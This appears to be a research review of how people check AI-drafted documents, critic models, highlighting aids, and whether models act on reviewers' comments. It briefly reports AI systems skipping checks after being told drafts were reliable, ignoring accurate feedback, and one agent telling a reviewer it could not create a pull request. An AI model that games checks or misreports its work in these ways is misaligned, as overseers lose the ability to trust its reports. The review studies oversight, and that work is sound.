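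These estimates probably overstate how much clinicians would edit, because someone working from a draft will keep acceptable sentences they would never have written. In Song and colleagues' study, the wording of the edited notes overlapped more with the AI draft (0.83 out of 1) than with the same physician's handwritten note (0.69). But Seegmiller and colleagues didn't count the time it takes to read a draft and decide what to keep, and they haven't yet timed clinicians at work. Tim Burdick, a physician on the team, guesses that drafts will bring substantial benefits once clinicians have to change less than 30% of the content.

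Measured effects on time vary widely. In Song and colleagues' study, editing drafts cut physicians' median writing time from 69.5 seconds to 32. Blinded evaluators rated the edited notes above the handwritten ones. But they rated the unedited drafts slightly higher than the edited notes for completeness and correctness, so some edits may have made the drafts worse. Those differences disappeared when the researchers used only the first rating of each case.

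Time savings look smaller in everyday use. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that drafts saved about 20 seconds a reply in research at NYU, but warns that reviewing and editing could cancel this out. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system used 19.4% of the drafts. The system also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that were never answered, which gave staff more to read for no benefit.

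### How much checking is worth the time

Careful checking takes time, so it makes sense to do less of it as drafts improve. Lijo (2026) works out how much less in *Counting the Bandages*. The title comes from the efficiency engineer Frank Gilbreth, who tried shaving with two razors at once. This saved him 44 seconds, until he cut himself and spent two minutes on the bandage. Lijo argues that studies of AI often count the time saved but not the time lost to errors, because they stop timing before anyone discovers the errors.

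In the model, a draft contains a fault with probability q. If there is a fault, a reviewer who checks for V minutes finds it with probability

1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time needed to find a fault. The first minutes of checking are therefore the most productive. A fault that the reviewer finds takes R minutes to repair, while one that gets through costs c minutes later on, often for somebody else. The total expected cost is lowest when

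V = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

If q is below q†, the reviewer should not check at all.

Suppose a fault takes five minutes to find and ten to repair, but missing it wastes ten hours. Then q† is 5/590, or about 0.85%.

| Drafts with a fault | Best checking time | Drafts sent out with a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

When drafts improve from 20% faulty to 2%, a sensible reviewer saves 11.5 minutes but, surprisingly, lets just as many faults through (last column). Better drafts make the work faster but no more accurate, until they are good enough to send unchecked. Quicker ways of finding faults do improve accuracy, because a smaller κ lowers q†.

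Reviewers lose more time by overestimating the reliability of drafts than by underestimating it. A reviewer who thinks drafts are ten times more reliable than they are can save about 12 minutes per draft on checking and repairs, but lose 33.5 minutes overall once the missed faults are found. One who thinks they are ten times less reliable loses only about seven minutes. Stopping checks altogether requires strong evidence, since a team would need to check 352 drafts in a row without finding a fault to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.85%.

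The formulas assume that a draft has at most one important fault, that the reviewer knows the error rate, and that a reviewer who searches steadily will eventually find the fault. The last assumption holds much better for a wrong figure than for a missing risk. For example, an officer who has never thought about winter could reread the report many times without noticing that it omits a winter risk.

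Lijo also applies this accounting to an older experiment, which gave consultants a task that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants who had the model and an introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes on average, and 60.0% of them got the right answer. Those without the model took 37.7 minutes, and 84.5% got it right. Using the model was worthwhile only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes. The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or seen little reason to check carefully in an experiment.

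Lijo's own experiment tested an AI reviewer rather than people. A Claude model checked short financial briefs, each with nine figures, and could look up the correct value of one figure at a time. In one test, 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When told the true error rate, the reviewer let no errors through. When told the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure.

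The reviewer missed errors only in briefs where it hadn't looked up a figure that would have exposed the mistake. Whenever it looked one up, it corrected the brief. Its failures were therefore all of the first kind, whereas many of the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study edited a faulty draft and still missed the error. Lijo also told the reviewer to treat claims about past accuracy as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

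## Aids that help reviewers read

Review software can split an answer into separate claims, highlight the passages most likely to need attention, or list problems found by a second model, called a critic model. With the bus report, the officer might get "Rewiring the depot costs £1.2 million" as a separate item, see the figure shaded because the model's confidence in it was low, or read a note that the attachment gives a different number. All three aids influence where the officer looks, so they can draw attention away from faults they don't point out.

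### Splitting an answer into claims

DxHF is an interface for annotators who have to choose the more helpful of two answers. Shi and colleagues designed it so that annotators can compare single claims instead of whole texts. It prepares the answers in three steps:

1. The software splits both answers into sentences, and GPT-4 breaks each sentence into claims that contain one piece of information each, keeping to the original wording where it can.
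2. Another model scores each claim from 0 to 1 for its relevance to the user's request. Less relevant claims appear in paler grey, and the annotator can sort the claims by score.
3. The software converts each claim into numbers that represent its meaning, then draws lines between similar claims in the two answers. GPT-4 labels each line with a keyword.

DxHF would split a sentence such as "Rewiring the depot costs £1.2 million and would take eight months" into one claim about cost and one about time. If a rival report put the cost at £2.1 million, a line labelled something like "depot" would connect the two figures. The full reports stay on the screen, and pointing at a claim highlights the sentence it came from.

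In the main test, 160 people recruited online judged five pairs of answers with DxHF and five in a plain side-by-side view. They chose the right answer 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% without it, a gain of 4.7 percentage points. Among the 138 participants who were less than fully certain, the gain was 6.4 points. Judgements took 18 seconds longer on average with DxHF. Guessing would be right half the time, so people found these choices hard with either interface.

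An earlier simulation also suggested that splitting helps uncertain annotators most. A language model scored the answers for helpfulness, and a simulated annotator chose answer A with probability

P(A) = e^(βs(A)) / (e^(βs(A)) + e^(βs(B)))

where s is an answer's score and β is how closely the annotator follows the scores. At β = 0, the choice is a coin toss. When β was below 2, every method that scored claims separately did better than scoring whole answers. The benefit levelled off above 3, perhaps because the simulation gave every claim equal weight.

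Shi and colleagues then tested the separate features on 36 more people, who each made three judgements with the full interface, three without the links and three without the relevance shading. They were right 66.7% of the time with the full interface, 65.7% without the links and 63% without the shading. Each version received 108 judgements, so the full interface led the other two by only one and four correct answers respectively. Participants still rated it more useful (4.31, against 3.94 without links and 3.81 without shading). All three versions split the answers into claims, so the test doesn't measure how much the splitting helps.

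The answer scored as correct in these tests was the one that earlier crowdworkers had preferred in a public dataset from Anthropic. DxHF therefore brought people closer to the earlier crowd's opinion of what was helpful, which may differ from what is true. If the crowd had preferred a fluent answer with a wrong figure, an annotator who spotted the error and chose the other answer would have counted as mistaken. Shi and colleagues had also removed questions that required specialist knowledge. A company that wants consistent preference data may still value the result, but an officer who wants the correct depot cost has less reason to.

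Shi and colleagues warn that DxHF doesn't suit judgements about coherence, tone or style. One participant pointed out that people might analyse the claims and never read the whole text. In the bus report, every claim in the overlong opening would be true, though a long run of pale grey might show that most of it was irrelevant. The report omits the winter risk, so DxHF would show no claim about it. But if a rival report covered winter, its claim would have no match on the other side, which could alert the officer to the gap.

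### Highlighting likely errors

Highlights can show how relevant each part of a text is, as DxHF's shading does, or how uncertain a model was when it produced that part. One way to find the uncertain words is to run the model on the same text several times, each time with random parts of the model switched off, and pick the words whose predicted probabilities vary most.

*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested highlighting with 24 professional translators, who corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. Some translators had no highlights. The others had highlights based on uncertainty, on the output of a model trained on human error marks, or on earlier translators' edits. The highlights based on edits marked text that at least two of three translators had changed, and served as a best case for what software might achieve.

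No kind of highlighting made the translators consistently faster. Two-thirds of those given highlights worked more slowly with them on medical abstracts than they later did without them, some at half the speed. On social media posts, two-thirds worked faster with highlights, by up to three times. Sarti and colleagues suspect that highlights in medical text led translators to check terminology, which was slow, while style problems in the posts were quick to fix.

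The researchers had also planted 13 critical errors, such as reversed numbers and statements turned into their opposites. Translators with highlights corrected 16–20% more of these errors than translators without highlights. Yet most said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and several found them distracting. Only one of the translators given human-made highlights said they made the work faster and easier, so more accurate software may not be enough to make highlights popular.

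An aid can also show where a claim comes from. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that gave citations to people reviewing requests for default judgments, in which a court rules against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. With the assistant, reviewers were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 24–34% less time. They were checking legal papers, not AI outputs, but an officer who compares the depot figure with the attachment is doing a similar job.

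Other highlights help people compare many outputs. *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* (Gero, Swoopes and colleagues, 2024) describes an interface that can mark words unique to one output or passages that several outputs share. It can also group sentences that have similar wording and appear in similar places. In a study with 24 people and in eight case studies, users reported that it made some tasks manageable that they had thought too difficult. The controlled tasks were rewriting an email and identifying differences between models, so the study doesn't show whether the interface helps people find factual errors. An officer with ten drafts might notice that only two mention freezing weather. But if all ten gave the same wrong depot cost, their agreement could make the figure look more reliable.

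### Reading only what is marked

A highlight can make the surrounding text seem correct. In QE4PE, the translators working into Dutch changed about a third less text when they had highlights, and concentrated on the highlighted words. With the human-made highlights, a highlighted character was 4.33 times as likely to change as an unhighlighted one. When Sarti and colleagues compared the same highlights with edits by translators who had never seen them, the ratio was 2.55. The highlights therefore probably influenced where translators made corrections, as well as marking places they would have corrected anyway.

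The translators still read the rest of the text, since nearly half of the characters they changed were outside the highlights. In Italian, translators with highlights changed more than twice as much text as those without. Each combination of language and highlighting had only three translators, so some of these differences may be due to individual habits.

Code reviewers showed a similar tendency in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024). The 29 professional developers started without a ready-made review, with one by GPT-4, or with one that the researchers had written to cover every major issue. On average, they kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 had raised, and they concentrated on the places the ready-made reviews mentioned. These reviews saved no time and did little to help developers find severe problems. GPT-4 is an old model, but a better one won't necessarily stop reviewers from focusing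 on the places it mentions, because people have less reason to look beyond a list that is usually right.

The bus report omits the winter risk, so there are no words to highlight. A system that highlights text based on the model's uncertainty might also miss the false claim about maintenance, because a model can be confident in a falsehood that appeared often in its training data.

### Early critic models, 2022–2024

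A critic model can describe faults in words, including omissions. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained one to criticise summaries. They asked annotators to list as many faults as they could in summaries of long passages. Some annotators worked alone, while others saw up to eight criticisms from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

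Some of the summaries contained a flaw that a person had deliberately made hard to detect. Annotators found it 27% of the time when working alone and 45% of the time with the model's criticisms. For model-written summaries, they found fault with 54% when working alone and 78% with help. The people who had planted the flaws judged about the same share of criticisms valid in both groups (73% alone, 71% with help), so the increases weren't just due to annotators accepting bad criticisms. Annotators were told to read only as much of the source as they needed, which may have made the help more valuable. Most of the model's criticisms were about missing information. The model could compare the summary with the source passage, whereas a critic with only the bus report would have to work out what was missing.

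CriticGPT was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to find bugs in ChatGPT's code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one. The contractors checked that an existing critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts. They then compared critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used their ratings to train CriticGPT by RLHF. Knowing where the bugs were made it easier to tell a useful critique from one that only sounded convincing.

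The researchers compared CriticGPT with contractors who typically had five years of Python programming experience. The contractors spent around 50 minutes on each example. In the team condition, they started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them.

| Reviewer | Coverage of serious problems | Invented or trivial problems |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors alone | Lowest | Fewest |
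| CriticGPT alone | Higher | Most |
| Contractors with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between |

The people in these teams therefore helped mainly by removing false alarms. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own.

Longer lists caught more real bugs, but they also contained more invented ones. To control this, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques for each program and chose the one with the highest value of

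r + λn

where r is a reward model's score for the critique, n is the number of passages it criticises, and λ sets how much to favour longer lists. The researchers did not know which balance would be best for training models. The best balance also depends on the reader, since an officer with ten minutes may prefer three reliable comments to twenty doubtful ones.

CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT training data that annotators had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second annotator agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second annotators gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 24% comes only from answers where CriticGPT reported a problem.

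### People working with newer assistants

More recent experiments suggest that the form of the help matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built a fact-checker at Google DeepMind from a language model and a search engine. They tested it on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The checker judged each sentence 50 times and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that verdict. When that share was 62% or less, the researchers used people's judgements instead.

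| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI checker | 87.7% |
| AI checker, with people judging the doubtful sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing search results and quotations | 91.3% |

People judged only 280 sentences under this arrangement, and were right on 71.3% of them, compared with 60.5% for the checker, so its confidence was useful for identifying sentences that people could judge better. Seeing the evidence helped people, but they relied too heavily on the checker when they also saw its reasoning, verdict and confidence. As they gained practice, the evidence stopped helping and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate. A critic for the bus report might therefore do better to quote the attached estimate than to say that the figure is wrong.

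Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found similar overreliance across a wider range of tasks, including checking facts and recognising deception or unsafe plans. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, they collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. They tried two kinds of help. In one, a Claude Sonnet model suggested up to three answers in random order, with a reason for each. In the other, a Gemini model split the task into parts and filled in the parts it was confident about.

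| Measure | Claude's suggestions | Gemini's subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions, without and with help | 62.5%, 61.7% | 62.5%, 64.5% |
| Accuracy where the model was wrong, without and with help | 36.7%, 20.6% | 36.2%, 21.8% |

These are majority answers from groups of three people. When the model was right, help made them more accurate by 7.3 and 11.5 percentage points, and these gains largely hid the losses in the overall scores. Adding alternative suggestions did little to prevent the losses. On the deception questions, when Claude's top suggestion was wrong but another was right, people who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11% of the time. The researchers caution that they compared the conditions observationally, so the help may not have caused all the difference.

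*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of human oversight and describes how hard it is to help people judge a system they know is usually right. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, people judged only the sentences on which the system was least reliable, and the most useful help didn't include the system's verdict. This probably made it easier for them to disagree when the system was wrong.

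### What machine critics find now

Newer critics find many errors without human help. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing statements and others by deleting important information. The best of the 11 systems tested, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. Repeated runs of the same model caught no additional errors, so the improvement came from combining different systems.

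All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, a reader should ask whether they left out inconvenient results, but no system flagged the omission. A critic might miss the winter risk in the bus report in the same way.

Litvak didn't count false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper, and many must have been about something other than the planted errors. Some of these may have identified real faults in the original papers, and others may have been wrong. Even at a minute each, checking 51 comments would take most of an hour. The test also relied on a language model to match comments to planted errors, with only some checks by hand.

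Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) measured false alarms in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent astrophysics and machine learning papers, and also tested 12 AI reviewers on clean copies. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the problems reported in clean copies were clearly false. Mathematical objections were much less reliable. Among the leading systems, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

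Skepthical, the team's own system, detected the largest share of errors in astrophysics (70.6%), and GPT-5.5 detected the largest share in machine learning (81.1%). Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found 28.8% of the astrophysics errors when asked in one sentence to write a referee report, and 61.0% when given detailed instructions for checking each kind of error. The detailed instructions also led it to write and run programs to check the numbers, although it could run programs in both cases.

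Checking citations often required opening the sources. Skepthical, which has to retrieve and read the papers cited for key claims, found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 26.7%. It had no such lead in machine learning, probably because the models already knew more of that literature. Few models are likely to know a study of bus maintenance well, so a critic of the bus report should be required to open the link.

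Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors only at specific places in the text, and did not test for faults such as missing experiments. Their results are therefore encouraging for finding wrong figures and false citations, but provide little evidence about finding omissions.

### Should a machine read first?

The main argument for letting a critic read first is that it can find many errors before a person starts reading. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents per paper. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports a field experiment at a Swedish company in which developers generally preferred seeing an AI review at the start to asking for help as they went. Their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

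Machine-first review also suits large evaluations. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes having a language model rate every output and people rate a sample, with more human ratings for the kinds of output on which the model predicts human opinion poorly. An officer reviewing a single report could likewise spend the most time on what the critic handles badly.

But a second reader adds little if it misses the same faults as the first. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) makes this argument about doctors who use language models for second opinions. The chance that both miss a fault is

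P(both miss) = P(machine misses) × P(person misses, given that the machine missed)

Suppose the machine misses 29% of faults, as the best system did in Litvak's test, and a person misses two-thirds, as the physicians did in Biro and colleagues' experiment. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss about 19% of the faults. If the person looked only at what the machine had marked, they would find no new faults, and the figure would stay at 29%.

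Shi, Christ and colleagues found that help can increase this overlap. Without help, people's errors correlated less with a model's errors (0.41) than the two models' errors did with each other (0.60). People and Claude were both wrong on about 22% of the questions when people worked without help, and on about 28% when people had Claude's suggestions, so people lost some of their value as an independent check.

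Shi, Christ and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them the machine's. This would preserve a record of what they noticed, but it takes time and won't necessarily improve their judgement. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a trial in which a related technique, meant to make medical students think more deliberately, did not reduce diagnostic errors.

Humans and machines may be most likely to miss the same problem when it is an omission. Before opening the report or the critic's comments, the officer could spend two minutes listing what the councillors need to know. Someone who knows the town's winters might well list the longest route.

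## Whether the model acts on the comment

Suppose the officer has noticed the wrong depot figure and sent a clear comment about it. The next version may still give the figure as £1.2 million. If it gives £2.1 million instead, the comment may not be the reason, because a model asked only to improve the report might also check the attachment and find the mistake. Evaluators therefore need to measure both how often the revision makes the requested change (the incorporation rate) and how often the model would have made that change without the comment.

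In most experiments on whether models act on comments, a model also wrote the feedback, because researchers need thousands of comments and a known right answer for each. These simulated comments tend to be accurate and to the point, whereas real users are often vague and sometimes wrong. The results therefore probably show how models respond to good feedback.

### Revising with and without the comment

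Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured both rates on the same answers. To create the planted faults, they had a Gemini model alter sound answers by swapping a cause and its effect, replacing a name or number, reversing a condition, or deleting an essential detail. One deletion changed a database command so that it removed every account instead of only the inactive ones. The same model then wrote the comments, imitating a user typing in a hurry.

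They also collected 1,000 critical remarks that real people had made to chatbots, limiting the set to remarks that should apply to anyone asking the same question. The larger model in the table is Gemini 3 Flash, and the smaller is Qwen3-8B.

| Feedback | Model | Fixed without it | Fixed with it | Share of the remaining faults it fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, on planted faults | Larger | 86.3% | 95.6% | 68% |
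| Simulated, on planted faults | Smaller | 42.7% | 77.9% | 61% |
| Real users' remarks | Larger | 70% | 89% | 63% |
| Real users' remarks | Smaller | 26% | 53% | 36% |

The last column is the gain divided by the share of faults that remained when the model had no feedback, for example (95.6 − 86.3) / (100 − 86.3). The larger model gained only 9.3 points on planted faults, but this was most of the 13.7 points it could have gained. The paper's tables give slightly different rates for the smaller model on planted faults, 49.2% and 80.8%, which would make its figure in the last column 62%, almost the same.

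Both models restored deleted details about as often as they fixed other faults. The larger one restored 85.0% without a comment and 94.9% with one, which is surprisingly good given how often reviewers and critic models miss omissions. But these details, unlike the length of the town's longest bus route, were originally in the answer because a strong model had put them there.

The results on real remarks are much less certain than those on planted faults. A stronger Gemini model judged whether each revision had fixed the fault, and human annotators checked a sample of its decisions. Agreement between the model and the annotators, corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa), was 0.81 on 94 planted faults but only 0.24 on 63 real remarks. For planted faults, the model could compare the revision with the correct solution, whereas a real remark may be no more than "that is incorrect".

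Random mistakes by the assessing model would tend to shrink the measured gap between the two conditions. But its mistakes could also be systematic. If it credits revisions that visibly respond to a remark without getting the answer right, it would exaggerate the benefit. So the gains of 19 and 27 points on real remarks are in the same direction as the planted-fault results, but their size is doubtful.

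### How much the comment has to say

Don-Yehiya and colleagues wrote three versions of each simulated comment. One gave the solution, such as "it should be True, not False", one pointed only to the problem, such as "check your if statement", and one was just "wrong" or something as blunt. They tested each of the two weaker versions on 400 altered answers.

| Simulated comment | Larger model fixed | Smaller model fixed |
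|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Says only that the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Names the problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| Gives the solution | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Even a bare "wrong" helped on average, perhaps because it tells the model that there is a fault to find, but it did not help with every kind of fault. When the fault was a reversed cause and effect, the larger model repaired 79.6% of answers after being told they were wrong and 84.8% when told nothing. That difference could be chance, since there were only about 100 answers of each kind, but a model told only that something is wrong may well change a part that was correct.

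The smaller model improved far more when it was given the solution than when it was told what the problem was. If the officer already has the right figure, it makes sense to include it in the comment.

### A judge that prefers the unrepaired version

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also asked an LLM judge which revision was better overall. They gave the judge the user's request and both revisions, but not the feedback. For the larger model on planted faults, the judge preferred the revision made without feedback in 37.8% of cases and the one made with feedback in 27.2%, and rated the rest as ties. On real remarks, it preferred the revision made without feedback by 55.4% to 32.5%.

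That isn't necessarily a mistake, since both revisions may have fixed the fault and the one made without feedback may have improved something else. So the researchers looked only at cases where the revision with feedback fixed the fault and the other did not.

| Feedback | Model that revised | Cases | Judge preferred the repaired version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Larger | 205 | 54.6% |
| Simulated | Smaller | 574 | 80.9% |
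| Real | Larger | 215 | 34.0% |
| Real | Smaller | 274 | 54.0% |

When an original answer and its copy differed only by a planted fault, the judge chose the original at least 96.6% of the time for every kind of fault. But two revisions differ in many other ways. The larger model made more changes to facts, completeness and logic with feedback, and more changes to tone, concision and formatting without it. A judge swayed by the second kind of change might choose a well-formatted bus report that still has the wrong figure of £1.2 million for the depot.

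A judge also tends to miss the faults that a similar model would miss when revising. The researchers had the larger model judge the smaller model's 574 cases. It chose the repaired version 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the same fault unaided, but 72.2% of the time when it had needed feedback. The judge therefore did worse on the faults for which a comment is most useful.

Polishing the text first didn't make the judge favor repaired answers. The larger model revised some answers once without feedback and then once with it, and the judge compared these with answers revised twice without feedback. In the 123 cases where only the version revised with feedback had fixed the fault, the judge preferred that version 34.2% of the time.

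The figures for real remarks need more caution than the others. The cases were selected using the fault assessments that had agreed poorly with people's, so some of the "repaired" versions may not have been repaired. The judge also wasn't shown the remarks, so it may have overlooked a change because it didn't know the change was wanted. An officer who uses a model to check a revision should therefore give it the comments too. The 54.6% for planted faults is better evidence, because those answers contained an actual error.

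### Are users' remarks too noisy to help?

Liu and colleagues concluded that users' remarks are an unreliable way to improve answers. They took real complaints from two collections of chatbot conversations and had GPT-4o-mini write two new answers to each request. One drew on the old answer and the complaint, while the other used only the original request. A reward model then scored both.

For one of the collections, the answer that used the complaint won 48% of the time when the reward model was given the complaint and 19% when it was not. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models on each kind of answer. Training on the answers that used complaints gave higher scores in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, and lower scores in all four on WildBench, a set of longer ones.

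The rise from 19% to 48% supports Don-Yehiya and colleagues' objection that automatic scorers miss real repairs, because the texts were the same and the only change was that the scorer was shown the complaint. But 48% is still below half, even with the complaint shown, so the objection can't explain the whole result.

The comparison was probably also biased against using the complaints. The model that used them had to work with a bad old answer, usually from a much weaker model, while the other model wrote from scratch. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave the old answer to the model in both conditions, so their experiment better isolates what the remark adds. But they had already discarded just over half of the critical remarks as matters of personal preference, which gives some support to the view that users' remarks are noisy.

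A comment can also help a model fix the fault it describes without leading a scorer to rate the answer higher. The officer mainly needs the fault fixed, and on that point the evidence favours Don-Yehiya and colleagues, though it does not explain Liu and colleagues' poor training results on WildBench.

### Models that keep the wrong answer

An earlier study, *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), suggested that models resist even very good feedback. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several Llama models questions on mathematics, science and general knowledge. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini simulated feedback by explaining the mistake without giving the answer away. It had the right answer and sometimes a full solution. The tested model then tried again, up to ten times.

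Scores rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. On a set of hard competition math problems, even the best models finished 15–25 percentage points below what they could have reached by acting on all the feedback. On graduate-level science questions, the gap was 3–8 points. On multiple-choice questions, models often went back to an option after being told it was wrong.

Jiang and colleagues had another model sort the errors that Claude still made after ten rounds. In 62.8% to 100% of these errors, depending on the questions and the version of Claude, the feedback was clear and accurate but Claude failed to use it. Poor feedback caused most of the others. People who checked 50 errors from each task agreed with 96% of these labels.

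The researchers couldn't find the cause. Models that were more confident in their first answers were no less likely to correct them after feedback, and neither the familiarity of the subject nor the number of reasoning steps made a consistent difference. Different models got stuck on different questions. Having the model produce 25 answers and discarding those it had already tried helped, but scores still fell short of the target.

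"Resistance" may be too strong a word for some of this. The feedback didn't include the answer, so a model could accept the criticism and still be unable to do the mathematics. A model has much less to do when the comment is "the attached estimate is £2.1 million". The models tested are also old.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *RefineBench*, got nearly the opposite result with more explicit feedback. They used 1,000 difficult problems, including law essays and mathematics, each with a checklist of about ten requirements. In one setting, they simply asked a model to improve its answer. In the other, they gave the model the checklist items its answer had failed, which is again simulated feedback.

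Without guidance, the leading reasoning models' scores changed by −0.8 to +2.6 points over five turns, and GPT-5 scored only 29.1%. When given the items they had failed, most large models scored above 90%, and Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 18.7% to 98.4%. A small Llama model gained only 28.7 points, so following even explicit feedback takes some ability.

This seems to conflict with Don-Yehiya and colleagues' finding that a larger model repaired 86.3% of planted faults without help. The results probably differ because their model was correcting faults planted in somebody else's good answer, while the models in RefineBench were revising their own best attempts. A bus report that omits winter is closer to the RefineBench case. If the model missed winter when writing the report, it may miss it again when asked for a better version.

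However, Lee and colleagues' scores are a best case for feedback. The comments came from the same checklist the grader used, and the researchers had based most of the checklists on reference answers, so a comment about a failed item could nearly reveal the solution.

### Feedback or just another try?

A model that succeeds on its fifth attempt may owe this to the feedback or simply to having had five attempts. If each independent attempt at a task has a 30% chance of success, at least one of five will succeed 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, separated the two effects with a pair of measures, averaged over all the tasks in a test:

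- Pass@K is the chance that at least one of K independent attempts succeeds.
- Seq@K is the chance of success within K attempts when the model can see its earlier attempts and the feedback on each.

They compared these measures on several kinds of task, using simulated feedback throughout. Some of it came from critic models and some directly from the tests or grading criteria. These are some of the larger gains:

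| Task | Model | Pass@5 | Seq@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following complex instructions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.0% | 100.0% |
| Applying specialist knowledge given in the prompt | Claude Opus 4.7 | 6.7% | 50.0% |
| Answering health questions | GPT-5.2 | 7.5% | 80.0% |
| Writing research reports | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.3% | 26.7% |

Each row covers 30 tasks and uses whichever kind of detailed feedback worked best on those same tasks, so the Seq@5 figures are somewhat optimistic. Research reports are the closest to the officer's task, and almost three-quarters of them still failed after five attempts with feedback. The standard was strict, since a report had to meet every mandatory requirement without incurring a penalty.

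Across 26 combinations of model and task, there was almost no correlation (−0.08) between how much a model gained from extra independent attempts and how much it gained from feedback. A model's score on ordinary tests is therefore a poor guide to how much it will improve with a reviewer's comments.

The content of the feedback mattered a great deal. On the specialist-knowledge tasks, Yen and colleagues took the requirements that a first answer had failed and counted how many the best later attempt met.

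| What the model had when it tried again | Failed requirements repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier attempts | 36.5% |
| Earlier answers and the news that they had failed | 34.4% |
| A critique by a model without the grading criteria | 36.8% |
| A critique by a model with the grading criteria | 73.8% |

Comparing the third row with the first shows that the critic's critiques did no better than starting again, although the third row alone might look like a success. Critics that knew the criteria doubled the repair rate. In the bus example, the officer is the one who knows what the councillors will look for, so telling the model this in a comment may achieve much more than criticising the draft in general terms.

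In some programming tasks, telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 only that its attempt had failed raised its success rate 17 to 26 points above that of independent attempts, presumably because the model could work out why its program had failed. On the specialist-knowledge tasks, the average gain across six models was one point.

In the programming tests, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions and 6% of DeepSeek V3.2's were exact copies of the previous attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never returned a copy. In one case, the feedback showed that the tests used a different name for a function than Qwen's code did. Qwen's explanation mentioned the mismatch, but its revised code kept the old name.

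Other revisions changed the wrong thing. In one task, GPT-5.2 had to act as an adviser on ways to earn extra money and decline unrelated questions. It answered a question about whether AI had made painting irrelevant, and the feedback said it should have declined. In four revisions it still answered the question and changed only which painting job it recommended.

Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 label 842 revisions. It labelled 44% as dealing with all the feedback, 34% as dealing with some of it and 22% as dealing with none. A second model gave the same labels to 80% of a sample, but no person checked them. Even revisions that dealt with all the feedback could fail by breaking something that had been right.

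Success can also depend on how the software keeps the history. When the researchers replaced earlier attempts with a summary, success fell by 14.4 points on health questions and 7.2 points on research reports but barely changed on programming tasks. For a long report, sending the full draft and the comments seems safer than sending a summary of the history.

### Human comments on agents' code

The best evidence on comments by real reviewers comes from software development. AI agents submit pull requests (proposed changes that someone has to approve before they are merged into a project), and people comment on particular lines.

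*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,519 conversations that began with a person's comment on an agent's code. After the person's first turn, 17.5% ended with a related change to the code. When a person had written the code, the figure was 47.6%.

The 17.5% doesn't include every comment that led to a change, because about two-thirds of the conversations about agents' code continued, and some of those led to changes later. Zhong and colleagues also counted a change only if it survived in code that the project accepted, so an agent could do what a reviewer asked and still count as a failure if somebody closed the pull request without merging it. Agents and people may have worked on different kinds of tasks, so the comparison doesn't show that agents are worse at following comments.

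It does suggest that reviewers have to go back and forth more. Conversations about agents' code were 11.8% longer on average. In one of them, an agent offered to move some changes into a separate pull request. When the reviewer asked where it was, the agent replied that it couldn't create one.

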